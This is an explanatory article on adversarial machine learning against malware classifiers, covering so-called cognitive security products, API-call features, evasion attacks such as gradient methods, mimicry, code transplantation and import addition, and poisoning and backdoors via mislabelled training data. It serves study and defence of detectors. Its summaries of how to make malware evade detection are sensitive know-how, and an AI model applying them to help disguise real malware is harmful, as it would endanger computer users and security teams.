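# Securing malware classifiers in cognitive systems against adversarial attacks

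## How malware classifiers work and where they can be attacked

Malware is software written to do harm, such as crashing a device or stealing its owner's data. A malware classifier is a model that takes in a program and returns a label. The label may be "malicious" or "benign", a type of malware such as worm or Trojan, or a family, which is a group of programs that descend from the same code. Security companies build these models into antivirus products and the tools analysts use to sort alerts.

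Older antivirus software relied mainly on signatures, exact patterns that analysts had extracted from known malicious files. A signature fails once the malware's author changes the part it matches, and authors do this constantly. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites the security company Symantec's count of 246 million new variants in 2018. No team can write signatures at that rate. A learned model instead picks up statistical regularities from a large collection of labelled programs and applies them to files that nobody has examined. But an attacker who works out which features affect the model's output can alter a malicious program, or the model's training data, until the output is wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

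### What "cognitive system" meant

In the second half of the 2010s, several companies sold security products of this kind as "cognitive". *Securing Malware Cognitive Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (Ji, Bowman and Huang, 2019) defines a cognitive system as a self-learning system that combines techniques such as machine learning and data mining. It lists IBM, Cisco, SparkCognition and Cybereason as companies that had applied the idea to malware. The definition appears to be shortened from one in a cited IBM white paper. The Spanish edition of that white paper, *Seguridad cognitiva* (2016), also includes natural-language processing and human–computer interaction, and describes the system's purpose as imitating the way the brain works.

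Most of IBM's argument was about the missing parts. IBM estimated that 80% of the world's data was unstructured text, speech and images, which conventional security tools could not process. It proposed feeding thousands of research reports, news stories and blog posts into a system that experts had trained with pairs of questions and answers. Analysts would then correct the system's replies. Security Intelligence, an IBM site, described this as an addition to traditional tools, not a replacement. The white paper's approach to malware itself is close to ordinary practice. Software measures thousands of features of a suspicious file and groups similar files together, so that a new variant is grouped with related malware.

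The other vendors used the word differently. SparkCognition (2016) launched its product DeepArmor as the first "cognitive antivirus"; it split each file into thousands of pieces and looked for malicious patterns with groups of neural networks. According to Computerworld, the company had trained its algorithms on hundreds of thousands of clean and malicious files, using a thousand or more characteristics per file, and the product returned a confidence score. That is supervised machine learning. The launch announcement also mentioned natural-language processing, without explaining what it contributed. (DeepArmor is a different thing from DeepArmour, with a "u", the research prototype that Ji and colleagues built.)

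Cisco's Cognitive Intelligence service mainly combined evidence rather than classifying files. As Jusko, Nayyar and Khikhlukha described it on Cisco's blog in 2018, it combined web logs, network-traffic records and file behaviour into ranked alerts. One of its algorithms drew a graph of files and the internet hosts they contacted. An unknown file became more suspect if it connected to a confirmed malicious domain, and an unknown domain became more suspect if a malicious file connected to it. The post borrowed the term "cognition" from psychology, but the service's name may come from Cognitive Security, a Prague company that Cisco had earlier announced it would buy.

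Calling a machine learning system "cognitive" adds the claim that it combines several techniques, uses several kinds of data, and keeps learning after the product ships. This breadth can matter for security because rewriting a file's bytes does not by itself change the servers the file contacts. But the term doesn't refer to any mechanism that protects a model, and attacks on classifiers apply to any cognitive system that relies on a trained classifier.

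Vendors have mostly dropped the word "cognitive". Cisco renamed Cognitive Intelligence "global threat alerts" in January 2021, and Cisco (2024) set the end of the service for 31 July 2024. SparkCognition (2022) sold DeepArmor as "AI endpoint protection"; the company has since become Avathon (2024) and sells industrial AI. LevelBlue (2025) used the terms "AI-powered" detection and "agentic AI" when it announced that it had bought Cybereason. Some documentation still uses the old term, such as IBM's *QRadar Advisor with Watson app*, which describes "IBM Cognitive Artificial Intelligence" as helping analysts to triage incidents.

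### From a running program to a label

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to convert a program into numbers. Static analysis does this by examining the file without running it, including its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), its byte patterns and the structure of its code. This is fast and safe, but it is weak against packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until the program starts and so leaves little for a static tool to examine.

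Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine, and records what it does, such as making network connections and changing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Packing hides less from this method because the code has to unpack itself to run. But the record covers only one run, and some malware checks for a virtual machine and does nothing harmful if it detects one, or delays its harmful actions until the observation ends.

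Ji and colleagues used data from a 2019 research competition, collected through dynamic analysis of Windows malware. To do almost anything, such as open a file or reach a server, a Windows program must make a request to the operating system through an application programming interface (API). The analysis environment logs these API calls in order. One log in the slides for Ji and colleagues' paper begins with calls to open a registry key, create a file, create a section of shared memory and close a handle. The competition's organisers replaced the name of each call with an integer, though letters would also work.

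Suppose that a very short program makes the calls A B A B. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive calls, and counting every run of one, two and three calls gives six non-zero features:

| Length of run | Counts for A B A B |
|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| 2 | AB: 2, BA: 1 |
| 3 | ABA: 1, BAB: 1 |

These counts, together with a zero for every other n-gram in the vocabulary, make up the program's feature vector, written **x**. Researchers call this a "bag" of n-grams because it records counts but not positions, so the order of calls is kept only within a window of three. Real vocabularies are long. Ji and colleagues found 1,111 different calls in the competition data. These could form about 1.37 billion n-grams of up to three calls, and the data set has 106,428 of them as features. A typical program has non-zero counts for only a small fraction of those features.

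The classifier computes from **x** a score for each class. In a neural network the scores come out of successive layers of weighted sums, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. If *z*ⱼ is the score of class *j*, its probability is

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

With five classes and scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03, and the classifier outputs the first class. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.52 if the first class is correct and 1.52 if the second is.

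The decision boundary is the set of points in feature space where the two leading classes tie. A program whose vector lies near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. An attacker can look for changes that increase the loss, rather than reduce it as training does, to find the ones that reach the boundary fastest.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Ji and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they occur and by their purpose. An evasion attack alters the input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the model learns incorrectly. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) raised the evasion rate against a retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8% using mislabelled samples that made up only 0.5% of the training data. An exploratory attack seeks information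 about the model rather than a wrong answer. The attacker sends the model many inputs and uses the outputs to infer its decision boundary, its parameters or which programs were in its training data. This information may be valuable in itself, or it may help the attacker prepare an evasion attack.

Training labels can also be wrong without any attacker, which makes poisoning hard to recognise. Li and colleagues resubmitted 54,829 supposedly benign Android programs from Drebin, a public collection, to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. Of these, 12,496 were now flagged by at least one scanner. Li and colleagues describe this as contamination by a poisoning attack, but outdated labels are the likelier explanation, because the causes they suggest, such as scanners that had changed since the first labelling, involve no adversary.

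Evasion is the most common of these attacks, since it demands the least access: malware authors always control their own programs. Li and colleagues state it as a search problem. Given a program with feature vector **x** and correct label *y*, and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for a change **δ** such that

*f*(**x** + **δ**) ≠ *y*, with **δ** in *M*(**x**).

The altered vector is an adversarial example. *M*(**x**) is the manipulation set, the changes that the attacker can make to this particular program so that it still runs and does the harm its author intended. This constraint distinguishes malware from image recognition, for which most of the theory was developed, because an attacker can shift any pixel slightly and still have a picture.

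Researchers disagree on how large the manipulation set should be. Many allow only additions, on the view that an extra call does less damage than a missing one. Li and colleagues also allow removals, because real attackers can hide or replace parts of a program and a larger set makes for a harder test. Even additions have constraints. If the program A B A B makes one extra call, C, in the middle, the sequence becomes A B C A B. The count of C rises from 0 to 1, BA, ABA and BAB disappear, and BC, CA, ABC, BCA and CAB appear. The extra call changes nine features, and the attacker cannot choose them separately. A method that edits feature vectors directly can therefore easily create one that no program could produce. The first test set that the competition's organisers published had a simple version of this problem, with negative values for some features even though a program cannot make a negative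 number of calls. Those values would have revealed which examples were adversarial, and the revised test set had no negative values.

What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters and any defence. A black-box attacker learns only from the classifier's outputs in response to queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which may include the feature set or the training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute model and build adversarial examples against it that may also fool the real classifier, an effect called transfer. Papers use these terms differently. Ji and colleagues call their model a black box to the adversary but say the adversary may study its training data, which is a grey-box attack in the scheme of Li and colleagues.

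Evaluators often test against white-box attackers even though few real attackers know so much. Li and colleagues show formally that, under the same limits on what can be changed and by how much, the best white-box attack does at least as much damage as any grey-box attack, because a white-box attacker could choose the same changes. A classifier that withstands the best white-box attack therefore withstands the weaker attackers too, but nobody can be sure of having found that attack. On the Drebin data, one of Li and colleagues' hardened networks kept 71.13% accuracy under the grey-box version of an attack and 91.50% under the white-box version, so the attacker with more knowledge appeared weaker. They attribute this to gradient masking. The attack follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and the defence had made the gradient uninformative without removing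 the weakness itself, so changes that the attacker computed on an undefended substitute still worked.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because the attacker may know how the system works without designing the attack around its defence. Suppose a defence discards rare API calls before classification. An attack that inserts rare calls will fail, even if the attacker has every parameter of the network, whereas an adaptive attacker would account for the filter and insert common calls. A defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks has therefore not been tested thoroughly.

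### The AICS 2019 data and what the scores mean

The competition was the malware classification challenge of the 2019 workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS), which MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised. Its training set contains 12,536 malware samples, none of them adversarial. The classes are viruses, which attach themselves to other programs; worms, which spread on their own; Trojans, which pose as legitimate software; packed malware; and adware, which shows unwanted advertising. The test set has 3,133 samples, some of them adversarial, and entrants did not know which ones or how the organisers had made them.

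The AICS 2019 dataset is small by present standards. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, 2025) describes a benchmark with more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including a separate group of malicious files that antivirus products at first missed. AICS 2019 remains useful because two research teams tried quite different defences on the same data.

The organisers replaced the dataset's class names with integers, as they did the names of the calls, so nobody can tell from the data alone which type of malware the largest class is. (Ji and colleagues report 11,844 viruses and 11,253 worms, but the counts for their five classes add up to exactly twice the stated total. Li and colleagues' counts add up correctly.) The dataset also contains no benign programs, so fooling a classifier here means getting one kind of malware labelled as another, such as a virus as adware. This is a milder failure than letting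 a virus through as harmless, but it still matters because an analyst will probably treat adware as less urgent.

The classes are also very unequal, the largest having 17 times as many samples as the smallest, and this affects how to read every score. Consider a rule that ignores its input and always names the largest class:

| Class | Samples | Share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
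| 0 | 8,678 | 69.2% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1,883 | 15.0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 771 | 6.2% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 692 | 5.5% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 512 | 4.1% | – | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of samples that get the correct label. The rule scores 69.2%, which sounds respectable for something that has learned nothing about malware. Precision and recall show the failure class by class. Precision is the share of the samples given a certain label that deserve it, and recall is the share of a class that the classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

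F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. For the largest class the rule's F1 is 0.82. For the other four it is zero by convention, since the rule never names them.

Macro F1 averages the five scores with equal weight, which gives 0.16 here. The organisers scored entries by macro F1 so that a classifier couldn't do well by neglecting the rare classes. Weighted F1, which Ji and colleagues also report, weights each class by its size. It gives the same rule 0.57, hiding much of the rule's failure on the rare classes. Real classifiers can also have a macro F1 well below their accuracy. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, a plain neural network of Li and colleagues reached 93.2% accuracy on the unaltered training set but a macro F1 of 0.855.

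A rule that always predicts the largest class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set, so this baseline can change when someone builds a new test set, for example by altering some of the samples. A defence's accuracy means little until the reader compares it with the baseline for the same test set.

Detection means deciding whether a program is malicious or benign, and it requires two other measures. The true positive rate is the share of malware that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it wrongly flags. The AICS data contains no benign programs, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate, but Drebin can. Without an attack, Li and colleagues' undefended network caught 96.3% of the Android malware in Drebin and wrongly flagged 0.32% of the benign programs, for an accuracy of 99.28%. A rule that called every program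 benign would be about 88% accurate on the same data.

Most files on most computers are harmless, so even a false positive rate of 0.32% can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose the same network scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 96 of them but also raises about 320 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in four is genuine. A vendor can reduce the false alarms by requiring a higher probability before the product flags a file, but the product will then miss more malware. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate, since a defence may catch more altered malware simply because it flags more files of every kind.

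## Evasion: altering a program so that it is misclassified

An evasion attack is a search through the manipulation set for a change that produces the wrong label. The set is usually too large to try everything in it: an attacker who may add any ten of 100 absent features has about 17 trillion combinations. The label alone is also a poor guide, since it stays the same until the moment the attack succeeds. Attackers therefore work with the loss, which moves a little with almost every change. They look for

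max *L*(*F*(**x** + **δ**), *y*), over all **δ** in *M*(**x**),

where *F*(**x**) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes and *L* is the loss. Raising the loss lowers the probability of the correct class, and the label changes once another class overtakes it.

This version accepts any wrong label, but an attacker may want a particular one, *t*. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the targeted goal as minimising

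*f*ₜ(**x** + **δ**) = max *h*ᵢ(**x** + **δ**) − *h*ₜ(**x** + **δ**), with the maximum over all classes *i* other than *t*,

where *h*ᵢ is the classifier's score for class *i*. The attack succeeds when this difference falls below zero. A cautious attacker can keep going until it falls below some chosen negative number, which leaves a margin in case the finished program differs slightly from the plan.

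### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which researchers first devised for images, makes a single move:

**x**′ = Proj(**x** + ε · sign(∇*L*)).

The gradient ∇*L* has one entry per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each entry, which is +1, −1, or 0 where the feature makes no difference. The step size is ε. Proj moves the result to the nearest vector that the manipulation set allows.

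A toy detector counts three API calls, D, E and F, and computes the probability of malware as 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), with *s* = 1.2D − 0.8E + 0.5F − 1. A malicious program makes call D twice, F once and E never. Its score is 1.9, its probability of being malware is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. The gradient of the loss is (−0.16, +0.10, −0.07). With ε = 1, each count changes by 1 in the direction of the sign of its gradient component, so the counts go from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). The score drops to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the detector labels the program benign.

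One large step works here because the toy score is a straight-line function of the counts. In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, and a direction that raises the loss at the start may lower it further on. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

**δ**ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(**δ**ᵢ + α · **g**ᵢ),

where α is the step size and **g**ᵢ is the gradient at the current point, rescaled. Rescaling matters because the raw gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident of the right answer, which is exactly where most attacks begin. Li and colleagues tested four ways of doing it. The first keeps only the signs, as above, and so moves nearly every feature. The second divides the gradient by its length, and the third moves only the one feature with the largest entry. The last borrows Adam, an optimiser that engineers normally use to train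 networks.

Small steps produce fractional call counts, but a program can only make a whole number of calls. Li and colleagues allow fractional values during the search, then choose the valid vector with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the result. This rounding can undo an attack. In the toy example, a step of 0.4 gives (1.6, 0.4, 0.6), which lowers the probability to 0.71 but rounds back to the original counts. A second step gives (1.2, 0.8, 0.2), which rounds to (1, 1, 0) and evades the detector.

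### Adding features and copying benign programs

Two of the three changes in that example delete a call, and the malware may need both of those calls to work. If the attacker can only add calls, E is the only useful one to add, and each extra E lowers the score by 0.8. One extra call leaves the probability of malware at 0.75, two leave it at 0.57, and three bring it to 0.38, so the attacker can still evade the detector without deleting any calls.

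Several attacks follow this rule for features that are either present or absent. The Grosse attack adds the absent features to which the network's output is most sensitive. Bit coordinate ascent adds the feature with the largest gradient in each round. Bit gradient ascent adds, all at once, every absent feature whose gradient entry is at least ‖∇*L*‖₂ / √*n*, where *n* is the number of features. This threshold is the root mean square of all the gradient entries, so the added features have at least typical influence.

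In a mimicry attack, the attacker picks a benign program and changes the malware's features to resemble it as closely as the manipulation set allows. This requires no gradient. In a stronger version, the attacker imitates several benign programs and keeps the imitation that evades the classifier with the fewest changes.

Li and colleagues ran all of these on 800 malicious Android apps from the Drebin data. Their undefended network recognised 96.6% of the apps before any changes. The table gives the share it still recognised after the changes, first when the attacker computed them on a substitute network and then when the attacker computed them on the network itself.

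| Attack | Computed on a substitute | Computed on the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, best of ten benign apps | 35.3% | 11.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grosse (adds only) | 1.1% | 0% |
| Bit gradient ascent (adds only) | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bit coordinate ascent (adds only) | 0.3% | 0% |
| Projected gradient, signs | 0.3% | 0% |
| Projected gradient, largest entry | 0.3% | 0% |
| Projected gradient, divided by length | 58.6% | 3.0% |
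| Projected gradient, Adam | 52.5% | 1.1% |

Random changes did not help the attacker, since the network recognised all 800 apps. Attacks that only add features worked as well as any of the others, so a defender gains little from malware authors' reluctance to delete them. Networks hardened with adversarial training, which a later section covers, resisted the attacks much better. However, all these figures are for altered feature vectors, not working malware.

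### From numbers back to a program

Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, compare a byte with a pixel. Both take values from 0 to 255, and the same arithmetic can alter either, but changing a byte in a program's code may produce an invalid instruction or pass the wrong argument to a function. A vector that fools the model is therefore not a threat until the attacker turns it into a file that runs and still does harm.

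Counts of API calls have the further problem that they move together. The previous section inserted one call, C, into the middle of A B A B, which changed nine n-gram counts. The number depends on where the call goes:

| New sequence | Counts that change |
|---|---|
| C A B A B | 3 |
| A C B A B | 7 |
| A B C A B | 9 |
| A B A C B | 7 |
| A B A B C | 3 |

Now suppose the gradient points towards removing only the run ABA. No insertion of C can do that. Inserting C after the first A removes ABA but also changes six other counts, and inserting it in the middle changes eight others. Some of these changes may push the score back towards the correct label.

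Pierazzi and colleagues describe this in general terms. Programs belong to the problem space and their feature vectors to the feature space, with a mapping φ from the first to the second. For software, this mapping normally has no inverse and no derivative, so the attacker can't derive a program from the desired vector or follow a gradient back to the code. The attacker instead edits the program to get a vector near the target and accepts what they call side-effect features, **η**, which are unwanted changes that the edit required. The classifier receives **x** + **δ** + **η**. In the example, **δ** is the loss of ABA and **η** is the other six or eight changes.

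Li and colleagues ran a small test of how often a vector that looks good fails to give a working program. They picked ten malicious apps at random, altered them with the Adam version of projected gradient descent, and installed the originals and the altered copies in an Android emulator. All of them installed, but two originals and five altered copies would not run. The five included copies of the same two apps, so the attack broke three of the eight apps that had worked. With so few apps, the true breakage rate could be anywhere from under a tenth to about three quarters, and an app that starts may still have lost its malicious function. The test does show that the 1.1% in the table overstates what this attacker could have done with real apps.

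### What a real attack must satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack in the problem space. The attacker must use only available transformations, meaning edits that somebody could make automatically to a real program. The edits must preserve semantics. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice the original and altered programs must pass the same tests. The altered program must be plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, so it should come through unchanged if the defender strips out dead code or other redundant material before classification. The attacker then looks for the sequence of edits **T** that minimises *f*ₜ(φ(**T**(*z*))) for the program *z*, subject to all four conditions.

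They prove that a real attack requires a successful change in the feature space, provided that the limits on features reflect what real edits can do. Such a change is sufficient if the attacker also knows edits that can produce every permitted change to the features. Images nearly meet this second condition because anyone can set a pixel to any value, but programs rarely meet it. A defender who could show that no successful feature-space change exists would therefore also rule out the real attack, but a defence that fails in the feature space does not necessarily fail in practice.

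Many earlier attacks fail to meet at least one condition. Adding an unused permission to an Android app doesn't change what the app does, but a defender can remove it with a simple check for unused permissions. Inserted calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes, are also easy to remove. Pierazzi and colleagues instead copied working pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones and ensured that the new code would never execute. Each piece had side effects, so they measured these in advance and chose pieces whose total effect lowered the malicious score.

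They tested the attack with full knowledge of two detectors, which they had trained on about two thirds of some 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. One was the linear classifier also called Drebin. The other was Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights evenly over many features so that an attacker must change more of them. Every app the attack built evaded both detectors. This result excludes apps on which the code-analysis software crashed, which they considered a fault of the software and not of the method. Most insertions took under 100 seconds.

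Counting changed features, the usual measure of robustness, overstated how much harder Sec-SVM was to evade. An attacker had to change more features to evade it, but one transplanted piece of code changes many features together, and the altered apps had much the same size and complexity whichever detector they were built to fool. The altered apps installed and started in an automatic test, though such a test cannot explore everything an app does.

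Later work reports the two kinds of success separately. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack that alters a program's function-call graph, gives both the evasion rate and the share of evading programs that keep their original behaviour. A high evasion rate means little without the second figure.

### Programs that vary from run to run

Unlike static features, the calls that dynamic analysis records can differ each time the same malware runs, because of timing, the state of the network or deliberate randomness in its code. A change that the attacker computes for one recorded run may therefore fail to evade the classifier on the next.

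*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) adapts the fast gradient sign method to sequences of API calls. The attack finds the position where inserting a call would affect the network most, then picks the harmless call that best follows the gradient there. With full knowledge of the detector and a 20% limit on added calls, it succeeded 97% of the time on recorded sequences from 2,708 malware samples. Under the same limit, an earlier gradient attack succeeded 65% of the time and random insertion 27%. The new attack needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for the earlier one.

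They then modified the actual Windows programs and ran each one five more times. The better of their two strategies searches for insertions that work on several recorded runs at once. With additions limited to 5%, 87% of the new runs evaded the detector, and with a 20% limit, 75% did. The other strategy, which plans only for the longest recorded run, got 60% and 57%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 99%" for real programs comes from 72 of 73 runs in the most restricted setting. More insertions made the attack less reliable, probably because a small difference between runs shifts many of the insertions out of place.

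They compared the API calls of the original and altered programs over repeated runs and found the original behaviour intact in 89% of cases. They regard this as a lower bound, since some of the differences may be normal variation in the malware's behaviour. Comparing the programs' behaviour is still a much firmer check than arguing that added code can do no damage.

### Transfer and queries

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can compute the detector's gradient. An attacker without access to the model can build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer. This requires no queries to the detector, but its success depends on how similar the two models are. The attacker can also submit altered programs to the real detector and use its outputs to guide the next change. This adapts the attack to the real target, but the queries may draw attention.

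Adversarial examples can transfer between very different kinds of model. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and has no gradient. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's labels on Windows files, then built adversarial examples against the network. The network had only 74% accuracy, against the forest's 88%, but the fast gradient sign method still had a success rate of 52.9% on the forest, and ten-step projected gradient descent had 45.2%.

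They attribute the gap to overfitting, with the repeated steps exploiting quirks of the substitute that the forest does not share. That may be right, but the iterative attack also made changes about 21% smaller, which could account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues' results also don't fit a general rule that iterative attacks transfer worse. Their iterative attack that uses signs transferred slightly better than the single step, while the versions that use Adam or divide by length transferred far worse.

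The 52.9% also needs correcting because it counts all the test files that the forest misclassified under attack, including the roughly 12% that it already got wrong. Half of the test files were benign. Alevcan and colleagues changed 30 summary features, such as file size and average string length, but never turned the altered features back into files, so they describe their figures as an upper bound.

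Digregorio and colleagues tested transfer with real programs. They sent the runs of their modified malware to a second detector of a different design, which also examines the arguments of each call. Between 47% and 63% of the runs evaded it, depending on the strategy and the threshold. However, this detector could not reliably recognise even the original samples at the threshold its designers recommend. Digregorio and colleagues had to accept false positive rates of 10% to 33% to make it a usable target, so the result is weak evidence about a well-tuned product.

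The largest recent measurement, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), combines transfer with queries. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to alter malicious Android apps so that they evade detectors. At each step, the agent either adds a fragment of code from a benign app or submits the current version to the detector. It receives a large reward for success and a small penalty for every addition or failed submission. The agent trains on a substitute detector. Against the real target, it gets at most 20 queries per app, and each query returns only "malicious" or "benign", with no confidence score.

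The study used seven detectors, three sets of features and two training periods, which gives 42 possible models and 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. The test malware came from the year after each target's training data.

| Attack | Success, matching substitute | Success, all pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Greedy choice, based on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
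| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

A matching substitute has the same design and features as the target but different training data. Without one, the success rates of both planned attacks fell by more than ten percentage points. Random choice lost only about three points because it hardly relies on the substitute. McFadden and colleagues also found that the learned strategy transfers best. Reusing it on a new target succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than reusing the finished apps that had fooled the substitute.

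The random baseline is perhaps the most worrying result in the table. Random changes never helped the attacker in Li and colleagues' work, but here random choices got past the detector more than half the time. Much of the difference arises because every fragment came from a benign app, so even a random choice tends to add features that detectors associate with harmless software. Allowing twenty attempts also helps. An attack's success rate therefore depends on both the quality of the search and the quality of the material it draws on, so results from two papers that use different material can't be compared directly.

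The experimental set-up affects the results. McFadden and colleagues calculated each fragment's effect on the features beforehand instead of rebuilding and running every altered app, and they tested only malware that all the detectors had caught. When they required four antivirus scanners, rather than two, to flag an app before counting it as malware, REPLICANT's success across all pairings rose to 94.1%.

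### Adding imports to Windows programs

A Windows program contains a list of the API functions it expects to use, called its imports. Many static classifiers turn this list into a feature vector, with 1 for each function on the list and 0 for the rest. A program does not have to call every function it imports, so an attacker can add imports without changing the malicious code. This is a clear example of an attack that only adds features.

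In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) asked whether such additions could make malware look like a chosen kind of benign software. They collected 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malware and the rest were benign office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools. Their detector averages the votes of random forests and logistic regression models to classify each file as malware or one of the five benign types. The attacker knows the features and has similar training data but doesn't know the detector's parameters.

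The attack first finds the benign group that each malware sample already resembles most, so that the sample needs the least change to blend in. A generative neural network then scores each import the sample lacks by how much adding it would help disguise the sample, and the attacker adds the *k* imports with the highest scores. Since the detector's random forests have no gradient, the attacker trains this network against a differentiable imitation of the detector. For comparison, one simpler attack adds the *k* most common imports of the same benign group, and another adds *k* imports at random. The table shows how much of the malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 repetitions.

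| Imports added | Learned choice | Most common in the group | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The malware had 111 imports on average, so adding 20 increases the total by less than a fifth. Of the samples misclassified after 20 additions, the classifier put 99% in the intended group. The choice of imports matters more than their number, since adding 50 random ones had less effect than adding five well-chosen ones. The learned attack's results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 added imports. Each repetition tested only about 100 malware samples.

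Random additions failed here but worked for McFadden and colleagues. The attacker here drew random imports from the whole vocabulary, including those used by malware, and had one attempt per sample. A random fragment of a benign app disguises malware much better than a random function name does.

Dautartas and colleagues then added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted both versions to VirusTotal. The average number of scanners that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. None of those scanners was used to train the attack, so this is a transfer result. At least 12 scanners still flagged each altered file. The researchers did not submit copies with random imports for comparison, so some of the drop may come from rebuilding the file and breaking the signatures that matched it. They inferred that the malware still works from how they rebuilt the files, and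 did not test its behaviour.

They acknowledge that a classifier based on dynamic analysis could still catch the malware, because an unused import adds no call to the log recorded when the program runs.

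## Poisoned training data and stolen models

In an evasion attack, the attacker has to modify each malicious program separately to get it past the classifier. Poisoning can avoid that work, because a model trained on corrupted data may classify every program with certain features as benign. Stealing the model makes it easier to find modifications that evade detection, because the attacker can test them on a private copy and submit only the finished file to the real detector. Vendors find poisoning and theft hard to prevent because they have to accept files from strangers and return classifications to customers.

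### Where the labels come from

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Benign software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Vendors therefore get files from scanning services such as VirusTotal, to which anyone can submit a program. The rule for turning the scanners' verdicts into a label varies between datasets. In EMBER, a widely used benchmark of 1.1 million Windows files, every file labelled malicious had been flagged by at least 40 scanners. In Drebin, an app counted as malicious if at least two scanners flagged it and as benign if none did.

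Attackers can submit files too, but they don't control the scanners' verdicts. They can submit harmless programs that contain a pattern they want the model to associate with harmless software. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the scanners label the programs correctly. Attackers can instead submit malware that the scanners fail to recognise, which then enters the training set labelled as harmless.

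Some poisoning aims to make the model less accurate in general. A vendor that tests each new model on clean files will probably notice this. A backdoor instead teaches the model to pass any program that carries a chosen mark, also called a trigger or watermark. The model behaves normally on everything else, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem. (Ji and colleagues left poisoning out of the threats that DeepArmour was meant to resist.)

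### Mislabelled adversarial malware

Košťál and Jureček studied what happens when altered malware enters a training set with the wrong label. They started from RawMal-TF, a public collection of Windows malware with one part sorted into 17 families and another into 14 types. They ran five programs that alter malware, one of them in two configurations. For each file, they kept at most one altered version, choosing the one with the lowest malware score from a public classifier trained on EMBER and preferring versions no more than 1.5 times the original size. This produced 44,347 altered files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type.

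After alteration, 98.35% of the files that the EMBER classifier had detected in the family set evaded it, as did 92.20% of those in the type set. The first figure is less impressive because the classifier had caught only 42.1% of the family set before alteration. Most leading antivirus products resisted the altered files. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check that the altered files still work.

The poisoning experiment simulates a vendor that labels new files with a classifier the attackers had not targeted. A fraction τ of the altered malware fools this classifier too and enters the training set as benign, while the rest enters with the correct label. Košťál and Jureček trained 99 models on each part of the collection, one for each combination of eleven values of τ and nine amounts of altered malware, from 0.1% to 20% of the training data. They measured how much of a separate set of altered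 malware each model classified as benign.

Without poisoning, the model trained on the family set had an evasion rate of 26.1%. The rate rose to 92.8% when altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and all of them had the wrong label. The model's F1 score on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so a routine check before release would not have revealed the poisoning. The result depended heavily on τ, the share of added files with the wrong label. When τ was 10% or less, adding the files generally improved the detection of altered malware. When τ was 20% or more, adding them made detection worse at every amount tested. The model trained on the type set had a much higher evasion rate without poisoning, 72.9%, and tolerated a somewhat larger share of wrong labels.

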